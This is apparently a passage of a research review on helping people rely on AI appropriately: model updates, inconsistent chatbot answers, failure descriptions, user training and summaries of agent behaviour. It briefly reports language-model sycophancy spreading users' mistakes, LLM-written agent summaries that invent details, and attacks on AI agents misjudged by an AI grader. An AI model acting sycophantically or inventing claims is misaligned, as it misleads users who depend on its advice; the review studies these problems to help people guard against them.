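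A user who knew the old version well answered the 20 questions it got wrong unaided, got 15 of them right, and accepted the AI's answers to the other 80, for a total of 95. If the user keeps doing this after the update, eight of the 80 accepted answers are now wrong, so the total falls to 87 even though the AI itself has improved by five points. If the user knew where the new version fails, the total would rise to about 96.

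Bansal and colleagues summarise their earlier study, which found that a more accurate but incompatible update could make a team perform worse. They suggest training new versions to avoid errors on inputs the old version handled correctly. Developers could also tell users which kinds of input the update has made worse, since a higher accuracy figure alone would encourage the user in the example to change nothing.

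Just announcing an update may not be enough. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update. If so, they avoid relying on outdated knowledge but may also discard knowledge that still applies.

### What users do when they see an AI contradict itself

Chatbot users sometimes notice inconsistency without being told about it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. One participant, who was trying to find out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, saw ChatGPT date the car to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

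Participants said they became less confident when they saw ChatGPT change its answer and more confident when they saw it repeat one. Repetition is good evidence that an answer is correct if the AI's errors are random, but it is no evidence if the AI makes the same error every time. Users who ask again to check an answer may therefore become more confident in a mistake.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI that got half of them right. Some of its answers came with explanations that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

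Participants accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanations were consistent, 69.7% when they were contradictory, and about 73% when there was no explanation. Contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled out the extra overreliance that explanations caused, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the difference could partly reflect the three questions involved. Each contradictory explanation also contained the information needed to find the right answer, so some participants may have simply used the population figures to correct the AI. They could not do this if they saw only a warning that its answers vary. None of the explanations for correct answers contained contradictions, so the experiment does not show whether inconsistency also leads people to reject good advice.

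Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users. A designer could also show several runs of the same AI side by side, but there is little direct evidence on disclosing consistency this way. The closest comparison is Gor and colleagues' quiz experiment, in which teams saw answers from two agents and mostly cited the agents' agreement as the reason for their decisions. However, two different agents are less likely to share a mistake than two runs of the same one. Neither study tested a consistency score or a display of repeated runs, so it is uncertain how these would affect overreliance and underreliance.

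### Announcing a strategy and keeping to it

A person who acts alongside an AI over many rounds needs to predict what it will do next. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. They get 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is an 80% chance of another, so players have reason to consider how their partner will respond.

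The researchers had 180 people play seven of these games with GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI. Without any chat, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with the AI once before each game, they cooperated in 84%, and chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. Another 54 people, who played with a human partner and could chat before every round, cooperated in 76%, which was not clearly different from the 85% with an AI partner (p = 0.051).

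In the chats, the AI typically proposed cooperation and stated a simple rule, such as answering a defection with a defection in the next round. It cooperated in the first round of about nine in ten games or more, and when cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because the AI was predictable, so later chats had little to fix. In an earlier experiment between humans, chatting before every round had raised cooperation by a further 11 percentage points.

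The AI was just as cooperative at the start of games without chat, but participants had to find this out by playing. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three of these games and 52% in the last three. With one chat before each game, they both cooperated in 79% of rounds in the first three. Telling people what to expect seems to have raised cooperation from the start, to a level that experience alone had not reached by the last games.

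However, the researchers varied only whether people could chat, not whether the AI announced a rule or kept to it. Participants also made promises in the chats, and may have cooperated because they felt bound by them. The games with no chat also took place at a different university from the other games with the AI. A test of disclosure would need to compare an AI that keeps its word with one that does not, or an announced rule with small talk. Announcing a strategy may also let a partner exploit it.

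Anwar and Georgalos calculated how often players' choices matched the rules they had announced. When players said before a game that they would copy the other player's last move, 95.8% of their choices in that game were consistent with the rule. But most of these choices came after both sides had cooperated, when nearly any friendly rule would lead to the same choice.

Threats are a harder test, because they require a player to stop cooperating. In the games with chat before every round, players carried out their threats to punish a defection in only half of the 108 cases where the partner defected. These figures combine the AI's statements with the participants', so they do not show how often the AI kept its own threats. A developer who tells users what strategy an agent follows should therefore test the agent in situations where the strategy requires it to change its behaviour, and report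 those results separately.

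## Describing where the AI fails and training users before they start

Users can take a long time to learn from experience which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Developers can identify these cases by testing the AI and then tell users about them, either with a warning on each affected case or with training beforehand.

### Finding groups of failures

The simplest method is to test by subgroup. Developers label their test cases by subject, length or any other feature they suspect matters, and calculate the AI's accuracy for each label. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which groups are worth telling users about:

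- coverage = errors in the group / all the AI's errors
- error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

A group of problems needs to include many of the AI's errors and few of its successes. "Complex problem solving" might cover most of an AI's errors but also many of its successes, so a user who avoided the AI on all such problems would lose a lot of good advice.

The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 skills. They looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the AI got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. A user who learned to avoid GPT-4o for that skill would still encounter almost nine-tenths of its errors.

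Subgroup testing finds failures only in groups that somebody thought to label, whereas slice discovery algorithms work without those labels. They turn each test case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together, and then look for clusters with a high error rate. A person inspects each cluster and describes what its cases have in common, such as showing a stop sign in snow.

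These descriptions are often wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 people to describe where an object-detection model failed, using either clusters from two of these algorithms or random selections of the model's errors. The researchers then checked 180 descriptions against further photographs that matched them. Descriptions based on the clusters were more likely to be correct. But a description that fitted most of the photographs in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and people often described the same cluster differently.

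A cluster of errors can mislead because it leaves out similar cases that the model got right. A model that misclassifies 20 photographs of snowy roads but correctly classifies another 380 is 95% accurate on them, yet the 20 errors viewed alone suggest that it fails in snow. Developers should therefore test a description of a failure on new cases before showing it to users.

With language models, developers can also group tasks by which models fail them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) did this for 2,664 tasks and 18 models, and applied the same method to long conversations and to attacks against AI agents. In the agent data, an AI judge's estimates of how often attacks succeeded differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the success rates when the attacks were run. No clustering method can produce a reliable description of failures from grades this inaccurate.

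### Putting the failure into words

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that developers keep behaviour descriptions short and reserve them for common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear constantly. A description should also help users decide what to do if they don't accept the AI's answer. Developers might prefer to fix the failure, but retraining a model to remove one fault often introduces others, and the necessary data can be expensive or hard to find.

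A description precise enough for a developer may not suit a user. *EvalTree* (2025), a method for listing a language model's weaknesses in plain language, gives the example "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". Users would have to recognise this kind of problem before the warning could help them.

Developers can have a language model write the descriptions. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) start with 15 examples from inside a group and five from outside it. After the language model drafts a description, their algorithm finds the outside case that fits it best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples and prompts the model for a new draft. In one illustration, the group contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first draft mentioned the highway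 and the darkness but not the absence of cars. After the algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the model changed the description to an uncongested highway at night.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether such methods could rediscover weak subjects and skills that the researchers already knew about. An AI judge rated how closely each description matched the known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged 3.25 at best. Giving GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages between 2.9 and 4.5. The researchers also read the descriptions and found that those rated 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those rated 3 often left out something essential.

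### Showing descriptions during the work

Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions of where an AI fails with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten types and identifying ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers and also a description for any item in one of two groups that the AI handled badly. For the reviews, the description gave the AI's accuracy on that group. For the images, it named two types and gave the rate at which the AI confused them.

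Everyone labelled 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that its accuracy was the same in every task:

| | Main group | Weak group 1 | Weak group 2 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| AI's correct answers | 19 (95%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) | 22 (73%) |
| Reviews | Others | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | |
| Satellite images | Others | Clouds, glaciers | Meadows, golf courses | |
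| Birds | Others | Two species of wren | Two species of woodpecker | |

The researchers told everyone who worked with the AI that it was 90% accurate, to simulate a system that people would choose to use.

#### What a user could gain

Suppose a user follows the AI on the main group and answers the ten weak items unaided, with accuracy h. The expected score is:

correct answers = 19 + 10h

A user who is right on 90% of the ten weak items gets 28 out of 30, or 93%, which is 20 points better than the AI. If the user is right on 56% of them, the average for people judging the reviews alone, the total is 82%. At 30% there is no gain, because the AI is also right on three of the ten.

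This is a favorable test because the weak groups made up a third of the items and contained seven of the AI's eight errors, a coverage of 88%. If the AI had the same accuracy within each group but were 90% accurate overall, weak items could make up only about 8% of the work. A user who got 90% of those items right would then raise total accuracy from 90% to just under 95%.

#### What happened

People given descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone on the reviews, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. On the satellite images, where people scored around 90% unaided, the two groups did not differ significantly. The birds were the only task where the team with descriptions outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone.

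Comparing the two groups that had the AI is more useful, because they differed only in the descriptions. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task, but each group had about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The best evidence for descriptions comes from the woodpecker results. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than people who worked alone, and also worse than people who had the description. The AI's errors misled people who could otherwise tell the two species apart, and the description seems to have prevented this.

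Descriptions may also have helped people on items that had none. On the main group of reviews, people with descriptions beat those working alone by about 20 points, compared with about 14 for people who saw only the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that when people can attribute an AI's errors to a few recognisable groups, they see the rest of its answers as more dependable. Relying on the AI more was right here because it was 95% accurate on those items. However, they report no significant difference between the two groups that had the AI, so this explanation is tentative. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ either.

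### When the user has no better answer

Descriptions made no significant difference on the two weak groups of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

In principle, the warning gave participants enough information to correct for the AI's weakness. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict on all ten reviews where it was weak would get seven right instead of three, and 26 out of 30 overall. Participants evidently did not do this consistently. They may have read the warning as a reason to judge for themselves, and people's own judgement on this task is little better than chance.

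When there are ten possible answers, knowing that the AI is probably wrong doesn't tell the user which answer is right. If the AI is right 20% of the time, a user who picks at random from the other nine options will be right only about 9% of the time (0.8 / 9). Someone who knows nothing about birds should therefore keep the AI's answer, even though it is probably wrong. A warning can help such a person only if it also narrows down the alternatives. The woodpecker description did this by naming the two species that the AI confused. If all the AI's errors were swaps between those two, a user who chose the other species would be right 80% of the time.

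Another option is to teach people to do the task better. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the patterns an AI had learned about fake reviews, such as their heavier use of superlatives. They gave 400 people one of five tutorials, which used written guidelines, ten worked examples or both, and gave another 80 people no training. Everyone then judged 20 reviews without the AI.

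People were right about 60% of the time after any of the tutorials, while the AI was right more than 85% of the time. Only two of the tutorials produced significantly better results than no training. In a smaller think-aloud study, participants complained that there were too many guidelines to remember and that they could not see why particular words indicated a fake. Still, 74% of those who took a tutorial in the main experiment called it useful. The tutorials also could not teach people when to distrust the AI, because they used only examples the AI had classified correctly.

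### Teaching with selected examples

Users can work out where an AI fails from examples instead of reading a description. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag developed an algorithm to choose these examples. They assume that a person who meets a new case recalls similar ones from training and does whatever was right for those. Otherwise, they assume, the person follows old habits. Each example has a radius, which determines how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply.

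The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each case in a test set, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. Try each case as a teaching example, with different radii, and keep the combination that would most reduce the imagined learner's errors.
3. Repeat, taking into account the examples already chosen, until there are enough.

Developers can also require that every case within an example's radius call for the same decision. If learners behave as the algorithm assumes and respect these limits, the chosen examples will reduce error at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as much as the best set of the same size would. In a simulation of such a learner, four examples raised accuracy on an image task from 91.0% to 96.3%.

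Real learners did much worse. The researchers recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages or let a simulated AI answer them. This AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 had nine lessons. In each lesson, participants answered a question, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples and typical words from the same region, and wrote down a rule. Another group studied examples chosen by LIME, an older method that highlights the words that influenced an AI's output. The remaining 50 had no training.

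Of the people taught with the new algorithm, 25 wrote correct rules, such as that the AI was good at questions about a certain topic. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question rather than its topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Only 14 of the 50 people taught with LIME wrote correct rules.

The researchers scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The group taught with the new algorithm averaged 58.2, and the untrained group 57.6. This comparison put the trained group at some disadvantage, because only untrained participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among the trained participants, those with correct rules averaged 62.8 and the rest 53.5. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people both learn more and answer better.

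Even people with correct rules often failed to apply them. They scored 73.9 on questions they answered themselves but 53.4 on those they gave to the AI. The AI would have scored 46.7 if it had answered everything, so they chose what to give it only slightly better than at random. Someone who consistently followed correct rules would have scored close to 100 on the questions they gave to the AI, because it never failed on its good topics.

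### Teaching written rules

Half of these learners could not infer the rule, so Mozannar and colleagues gave participants the rule in their 2023 experiments. They also changed the algorithm to search for regions where a single instruction, to use the AI or to ignore it, would most improve on what people already do. The search uses data on how accurate people are alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. A region where the AI often fails therefore needs no lesson if people already ignore the AI there.

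Training began with a "human-AI card", a one-page summary of the AI's inputs, outputs and training data. The card also gave the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on several subgroups. Participants then worked through the lessons. In each one, they attempted a case, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw the description of the region, the recommended action and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

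The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, 50 people per group looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some participants saw the recommended action beside the AI's answer during the test, either as well as the lessons or instead of them.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
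|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after lessons, and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic light task by 5.4 points compared with using the AI without training (p = 0.042). No other addition to the AI's answers made a significant difference on either task. On the exam questions, recommendations without lessons appeared to lower accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question, but the drop in accuracy was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

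It is unclear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on traffic light examples chosen by a slice discovery algorithm, with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was only about two points worse than the full lessons, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The card's effect is also unknown, because everyone who used the AI saw it, including those without lessons. Some of its figures would have been hard to use. According to the card, the AI was 62% accurate on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none, but someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light cannot tell which figure applies. Subgroup accuracy helps users only if they can recognise the subgroup before they know the answer.

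When the AI got an exam question wrong, people probably seldom had a better answer. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes wrote in its explanations that it could not answer, which would have warned untrained participants too.

### Reading about the AI or practising with it

People who work alongside an AI need to know how it chooses its actions as well as where it is weak. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching this. In a simulated surveillance game, a person and an AI agent each flew an aircraft to identify targets and the weapons that some of them carried. Identifying weapons meant flying within their range, and the agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the person's.

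The 60 participants, nearly all experienced gamers, formed three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document on the agent's strengths, weaknesses and decision rules. Another played a practice round with the agent. The control group learned only how to command it. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

The three groups' average scores were almost identical: 1,287 after reading, 1,295 after practice and 1,275 for the control group. But both trained groups were quicker to give the dangerous work of identifying weapons to the sturdier agent. The control group began to do the same in later rounds, so training mainly helped people learn this sooner.

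People who had read the document often gave the agent all the dangerous work. This protected their aircraft and reliably earned about 1,300 points. But the agent could not identify every weapon in time on its own, so these players missed the large bonus for finishing early. People in the practice group experimented more and were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities. They also reported more effort and frustration than the other groups.

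Neither kind of training gave people an accurate picture of the agent's rules. In a three-question quiz after the last round, readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, people who had practised 1.84 and the control group 1.50. The differences were not significant. One question was whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map that had six more targets than any other. It would not, because its rule required a lead of at least seven, but only 45% of the readers answered correctly. Most participants said the formulas behind the agent's priorities were too complicated to use during play. They found it more useful to know roughly how the agent chose its path and that it could survive more damage.

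Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test this combination. Eight of the readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, which suggests that practice right after reading would help.

### Teaching people about language models

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lessons on exam questions had taught people more than their scores showed, so they repeated the lessons and this time measured whether people could predict when GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail. People can make that prediction without knowing the right answer.

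Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen people improved, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

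The results also varied widely by subject. The share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not really fit them, so a description can create mistakes about an AI as well as correct them.

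People use chatbots for far more kinds of task than there are exam subjects, too many for any developer to test and describe, and few users would read the results. Gor and colleagues recommend showing people a running record of where the AI has succeeded and failed in each domain as they work, instead of relying only on a summary written in advance. This record would cover the tasks each person actually does. But someone has to mark the AI's answers, and the record will be unreliable until it has a fair number of cases in each domain.

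Trainers can also concentrate on one failure that affects many tasks, such as sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with what the user already thinks. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people exercises in ranking items by their importance for survival. In each exercise, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with an AI and then gave a final one. They did this before and after training in how to write prompts, some of it general and some specifically about sycophancy. After training, the AI copied fewer of the participants' mistakes into its advice, but mistakes still spread through the conversations.

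General training can make people more careful without improving their judgment. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who attended a short workshop were less willing than others to accept vague prompts for a science task, and they asked the AI more follow-up questions. But they were not clearly better at telling vague prompts from good ones.

Even long training leaves people vulnerable to plausible errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice offered to some of the doctors, who scored significantly lower than those offered correct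 advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

A later trial gave users information about the AI's reliability as they made each decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. A comparison group saw only the advice. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case, and their diagnostic reasoning scored significantly higher. The ratings were averages of three other language models' judgements, so nobody had to list the AI's weaknesses in advance. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings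 only together, and the ratings would give little protection against an error that all the models shared.

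## Showing selected examples of how an agent acts

Developers can use selected examples to teach people about agents, such as game players or robots, as well as about classifiers. Without them, a user may watch an agent for a long time and see nothing informative. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, which would show a viewer almost nothing about how the car reacts when a person steps into the road. A policy summary shows users selected examples of the agent's behavior, usually as short video clips.

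### Finding the moments that matter

Most methods for making these summaries are for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's situation at any moment is its state, s, and its policy, π, is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. Many agents also learn a value for each action, Q(s, a). This is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can:

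Q(s, a) = r + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, b)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Amir and Amir's method, HIGHLIGHTS, uses these values to find states where the choice of action makes a big difference:

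importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

They tested it on agents that play a version of Pac-Man, where it works as follows:

1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. Keep the five most important states, replacing the lowest-scoring one whenever the agent reaches a state that scores higher. After each addition, ignore the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap.
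3. Show each of the five states in a clip of 40 steps, ten of which come after the important moment.

Here is an invented example with three states that a driving agent might reach.

| State | Brake | Keep going | Move left | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 95 | 100 | 98 | 5 | 2 |
| Car ahead stops suddenly | 80 | −100 | 78 | 180 | 2 |
| Exit for the destination | 35 | 40 | 90 | 55 | 50 |

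If the summary had room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS would show the sudden stop and the exit. If another car then stopped suddenly, in a state with an importance of 170, HIGHLIGHTS would replace the exit with this second emergency stop. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids such near-duplicates by comparing each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. The second emergency stop scores lower than the first, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves it out and keeps the exit.

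The score depends heavily on which actions are possible, a weakness that Amir and Amir acknowledge. If the driving agent could also steer into a barrier at any time, with a value of −100, the open road would score 200, the exit 190 and the sudden stop 180, so the open road would rank first despite being the dullest state. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a later version of the score, which subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. This removes the barrier problem, but it gives the sudden stop a score of only 2, because braking and moving left are almost equally good.

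Amir and Amir showed people summaries of Pac-Man agents of differing skill and asked which one they would choose to play for them. People chose the better agent significantly more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the start of the agent's play. The HIGHLIGHTS variant that leaves out near-duplicate clips improved their choices further.

### Choosing examples a person could generalise from

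HIGHLIGHTS takes no account of what viewers will conclude from the clips. Other methods start with a model of how people learn and choose the examples from which such a learner could best predict the agent's other actions. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, express the goal as:

choose k examples, T, to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

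M is the model of the learner, π̂(T, M) is the policy this learner would infer from the examples, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. The researchers compared two models of the learner:

- **Inverse reinforcement learning:** the learner works out what the agent is trying to achieve, then predicts the actions that would achieve it.
- **Imitation learning:** the learner looks for similar examples and expects the agent to do the same again.

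In simulations, learners predicted an agent's moves much less accurately when the examples they saw had been chosen for a different kind of learner. On nine questions about a grid of coloured tiles, they predicted 78% to 100% of the moves from examples chosen for their own kind, but only 11% to 22% from examples chosen for the other kind.

The researchers then tested 147 people. Some predicted moves on the coloured grid, while others predicted which drugs an agent would give to simulated HIV patients, based on the patients' test results. In the drug task, 78% of people said they had looked for similar cases, and only one described working out the agent's aim. People who saw examples chosen for imitation were right 45% of the time, and those who saw examples chosen for inferring goals were right 33% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

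On the grid, the choice of examples made no difference (38% and 37% correct, where guessing would give 20%). More people described inferring the agent's goal (27%) than looking for similar cases (15%), and those who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27%. But they chose this approach themselves, so they may have understood the task better. Some people relied on the wrong features. One thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour.

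Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy similar cases when a task is unfamiliar. A designer would therefore need to find out how the intended users reason before choosing examples. Even with well-matched examples, people were wrong more than half the time.

Examples could also be chosen based on what a user already believes. Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein propose a way to do this in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They score a possible example by dividing the probability of the agent's action under its true rewards by its average probability under the rewards the user considers plausible. If the agent turns left 80% of the time, an example of it turning left scores 4 for a user who expects this 20% of the time, but 1 for a user who expects it 80% of the time. The method therefore favours examples that contradict the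 user's assumptions. So far they have tested it only on simulated users.

### How a summary can mislead

Important moments are often unusual, so a car that drives uneventfully for weeks might appear to be constantly about to crash in its five most important clips. The clips also don't show how often such moments occur or how often the agent handles them well.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the choice of clips affects how people judge an agent's capabilities and limitations. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Participants watched clips of three agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on logs. The first agent played well and averaged level 4.6. The second could detect cars from far away, which made it too cautious, and it averaged level 2.0.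 The third had learned with a huge penalty for falling in the river. It never crossed the river and never got past level 1.

The researchers made 11 kinds of summary, and each participant saw six of them. For each kind, the researchers compared participants' average ratings of the three agents with the agents' actual relative performance. A score of 0 means the two patterns matched, and 1 is the greatest possible mismatch.

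| Clips shown | Which agents can reach high levels | Which agents need help |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Situations the agent values highly | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Situations the agent values least | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One longer clip, from a bad position to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

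Seeing common situations helped people judge accurately which agents could reach high levels, but not which needed help, while seeing rare situations did the reverse. A mix of the two worked well for both questions. Showing a bit of everything did not, possibly because the variety confused people, and it also left them the least confident in their answers. These scores compare averages for only three agents, so small differences between them mean little.

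No summary seemed to reveal the third agent's problem, but this is partly because the test was flawed. Sequeira and Gervasio measured how much practice an agent needed in each part of the game by how often it died there. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so they scored participants as wrong for correctly answering that it needed practice there. Participants also thought they were watching human players, and people may interpret an AI's mistakes differently.

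Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for the agent's overall performance and a short description of what the clips show. A viewer who knows the clips show rare situations has less reason to treat them as typical.

#### When two agents look alike

Summaries can be particularly unhelpful to someone choosing between two competent agents. Both agents may rate the same moments as important and act correctly in them, so their clips look alike even if one agent is much worse the rest of the time. When the clips differ, they show different situations, so the viewer cannot tell what one agent would have done in the other's situation.

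Amitai and Amir's solution is to show where the agents disagree. Their algorithm lets one agent play and asks the other, at every step, what it would do. When the answers differ, the second agent acts on its own for a few steps, and the algorithm compares where the two end up:

importance = |V(where the first agent ends up) − V(where the second ends up)|

V is the sum of both agents' ratings of a state, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agents rate one outcome 0.9 and 0.8 and the other 0.4 and 0.3, V is 1.7 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so the disagreement scores 1.0. If one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right but they end up in the same place, the disagreement scores 0. The viewer sees the five highest-scoring disagreements, with both agents on screen together. The algorithm then repeats the process with the second agent leading, because the leader determines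 which situations come up.

The researchers asked 74 people to pick the better player from pairs of Frogger agents. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000, yet people who watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent struggled to identify the better one. Some called the best agent indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which its frog leapt between logs. People who watched videos of the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. They were not significantly more confident, however, so the HIGHLIGHTS group had little sense that their videos were missing anything.

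The advantage was smaller when 45 people compared the driving styles of agents on a simulated motorway. Disagreement summaries were significantly better for one pair, but mainly because of a coincidence. The HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent that gave priority to keeping its distance from other cars all showed it in the right-hand lane, which the other agent favoured. Disagreement clips could also mislead. In some, an agent that gave priority to a clear road had no cars in its lane, so it drove fast and seemed to put less weight on keeping its distance than it did. With only five clips, people can mistake a coincidence for a habit, whichever method chose the clips.

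Disagreement summaries also show only how two agents differ, and both may be bad at the task. Summaries comparing an agent's old and new versions might help a user after an update, but Amitai and Amir did not test this.

### Describing the agent in words

With video, viewers have to work out the agent's pattern of behaviour themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to describe the pattern for them. Software records 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour and turns everything the agent sees and does into sentences. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then writes ten summaries of this log, and the researchers use a fairly typical one. The log is easy to produce for a simple simulated world, but a real robot would need another AI system to describe what its cameras see, which could introduce more errors.

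Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The AI's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with half marks for partial matches. The students also checked the AI's points and gave them a score of 82%. Some of the remaining points may have been true but not visible in two minutes of video. Others, such as a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls, were probably invented.

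Errors like these are hard for a user to spot in fluent text. One published summary describes an agent that has to find a key and unlock a door. According to the summary, the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them, but the researchers had designed the agent to see every square in front of it. The summary also refers to 70 episodes, when there were 50. The 70 may come from the limit of 70 steps per episode, which was in the language model's instructions.

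In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the language model's written summary was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. Some liked that the summary explained why the agent acted as it did. But the model had only a record of what the agent saw and did, so any reasons in the summary were guesses.

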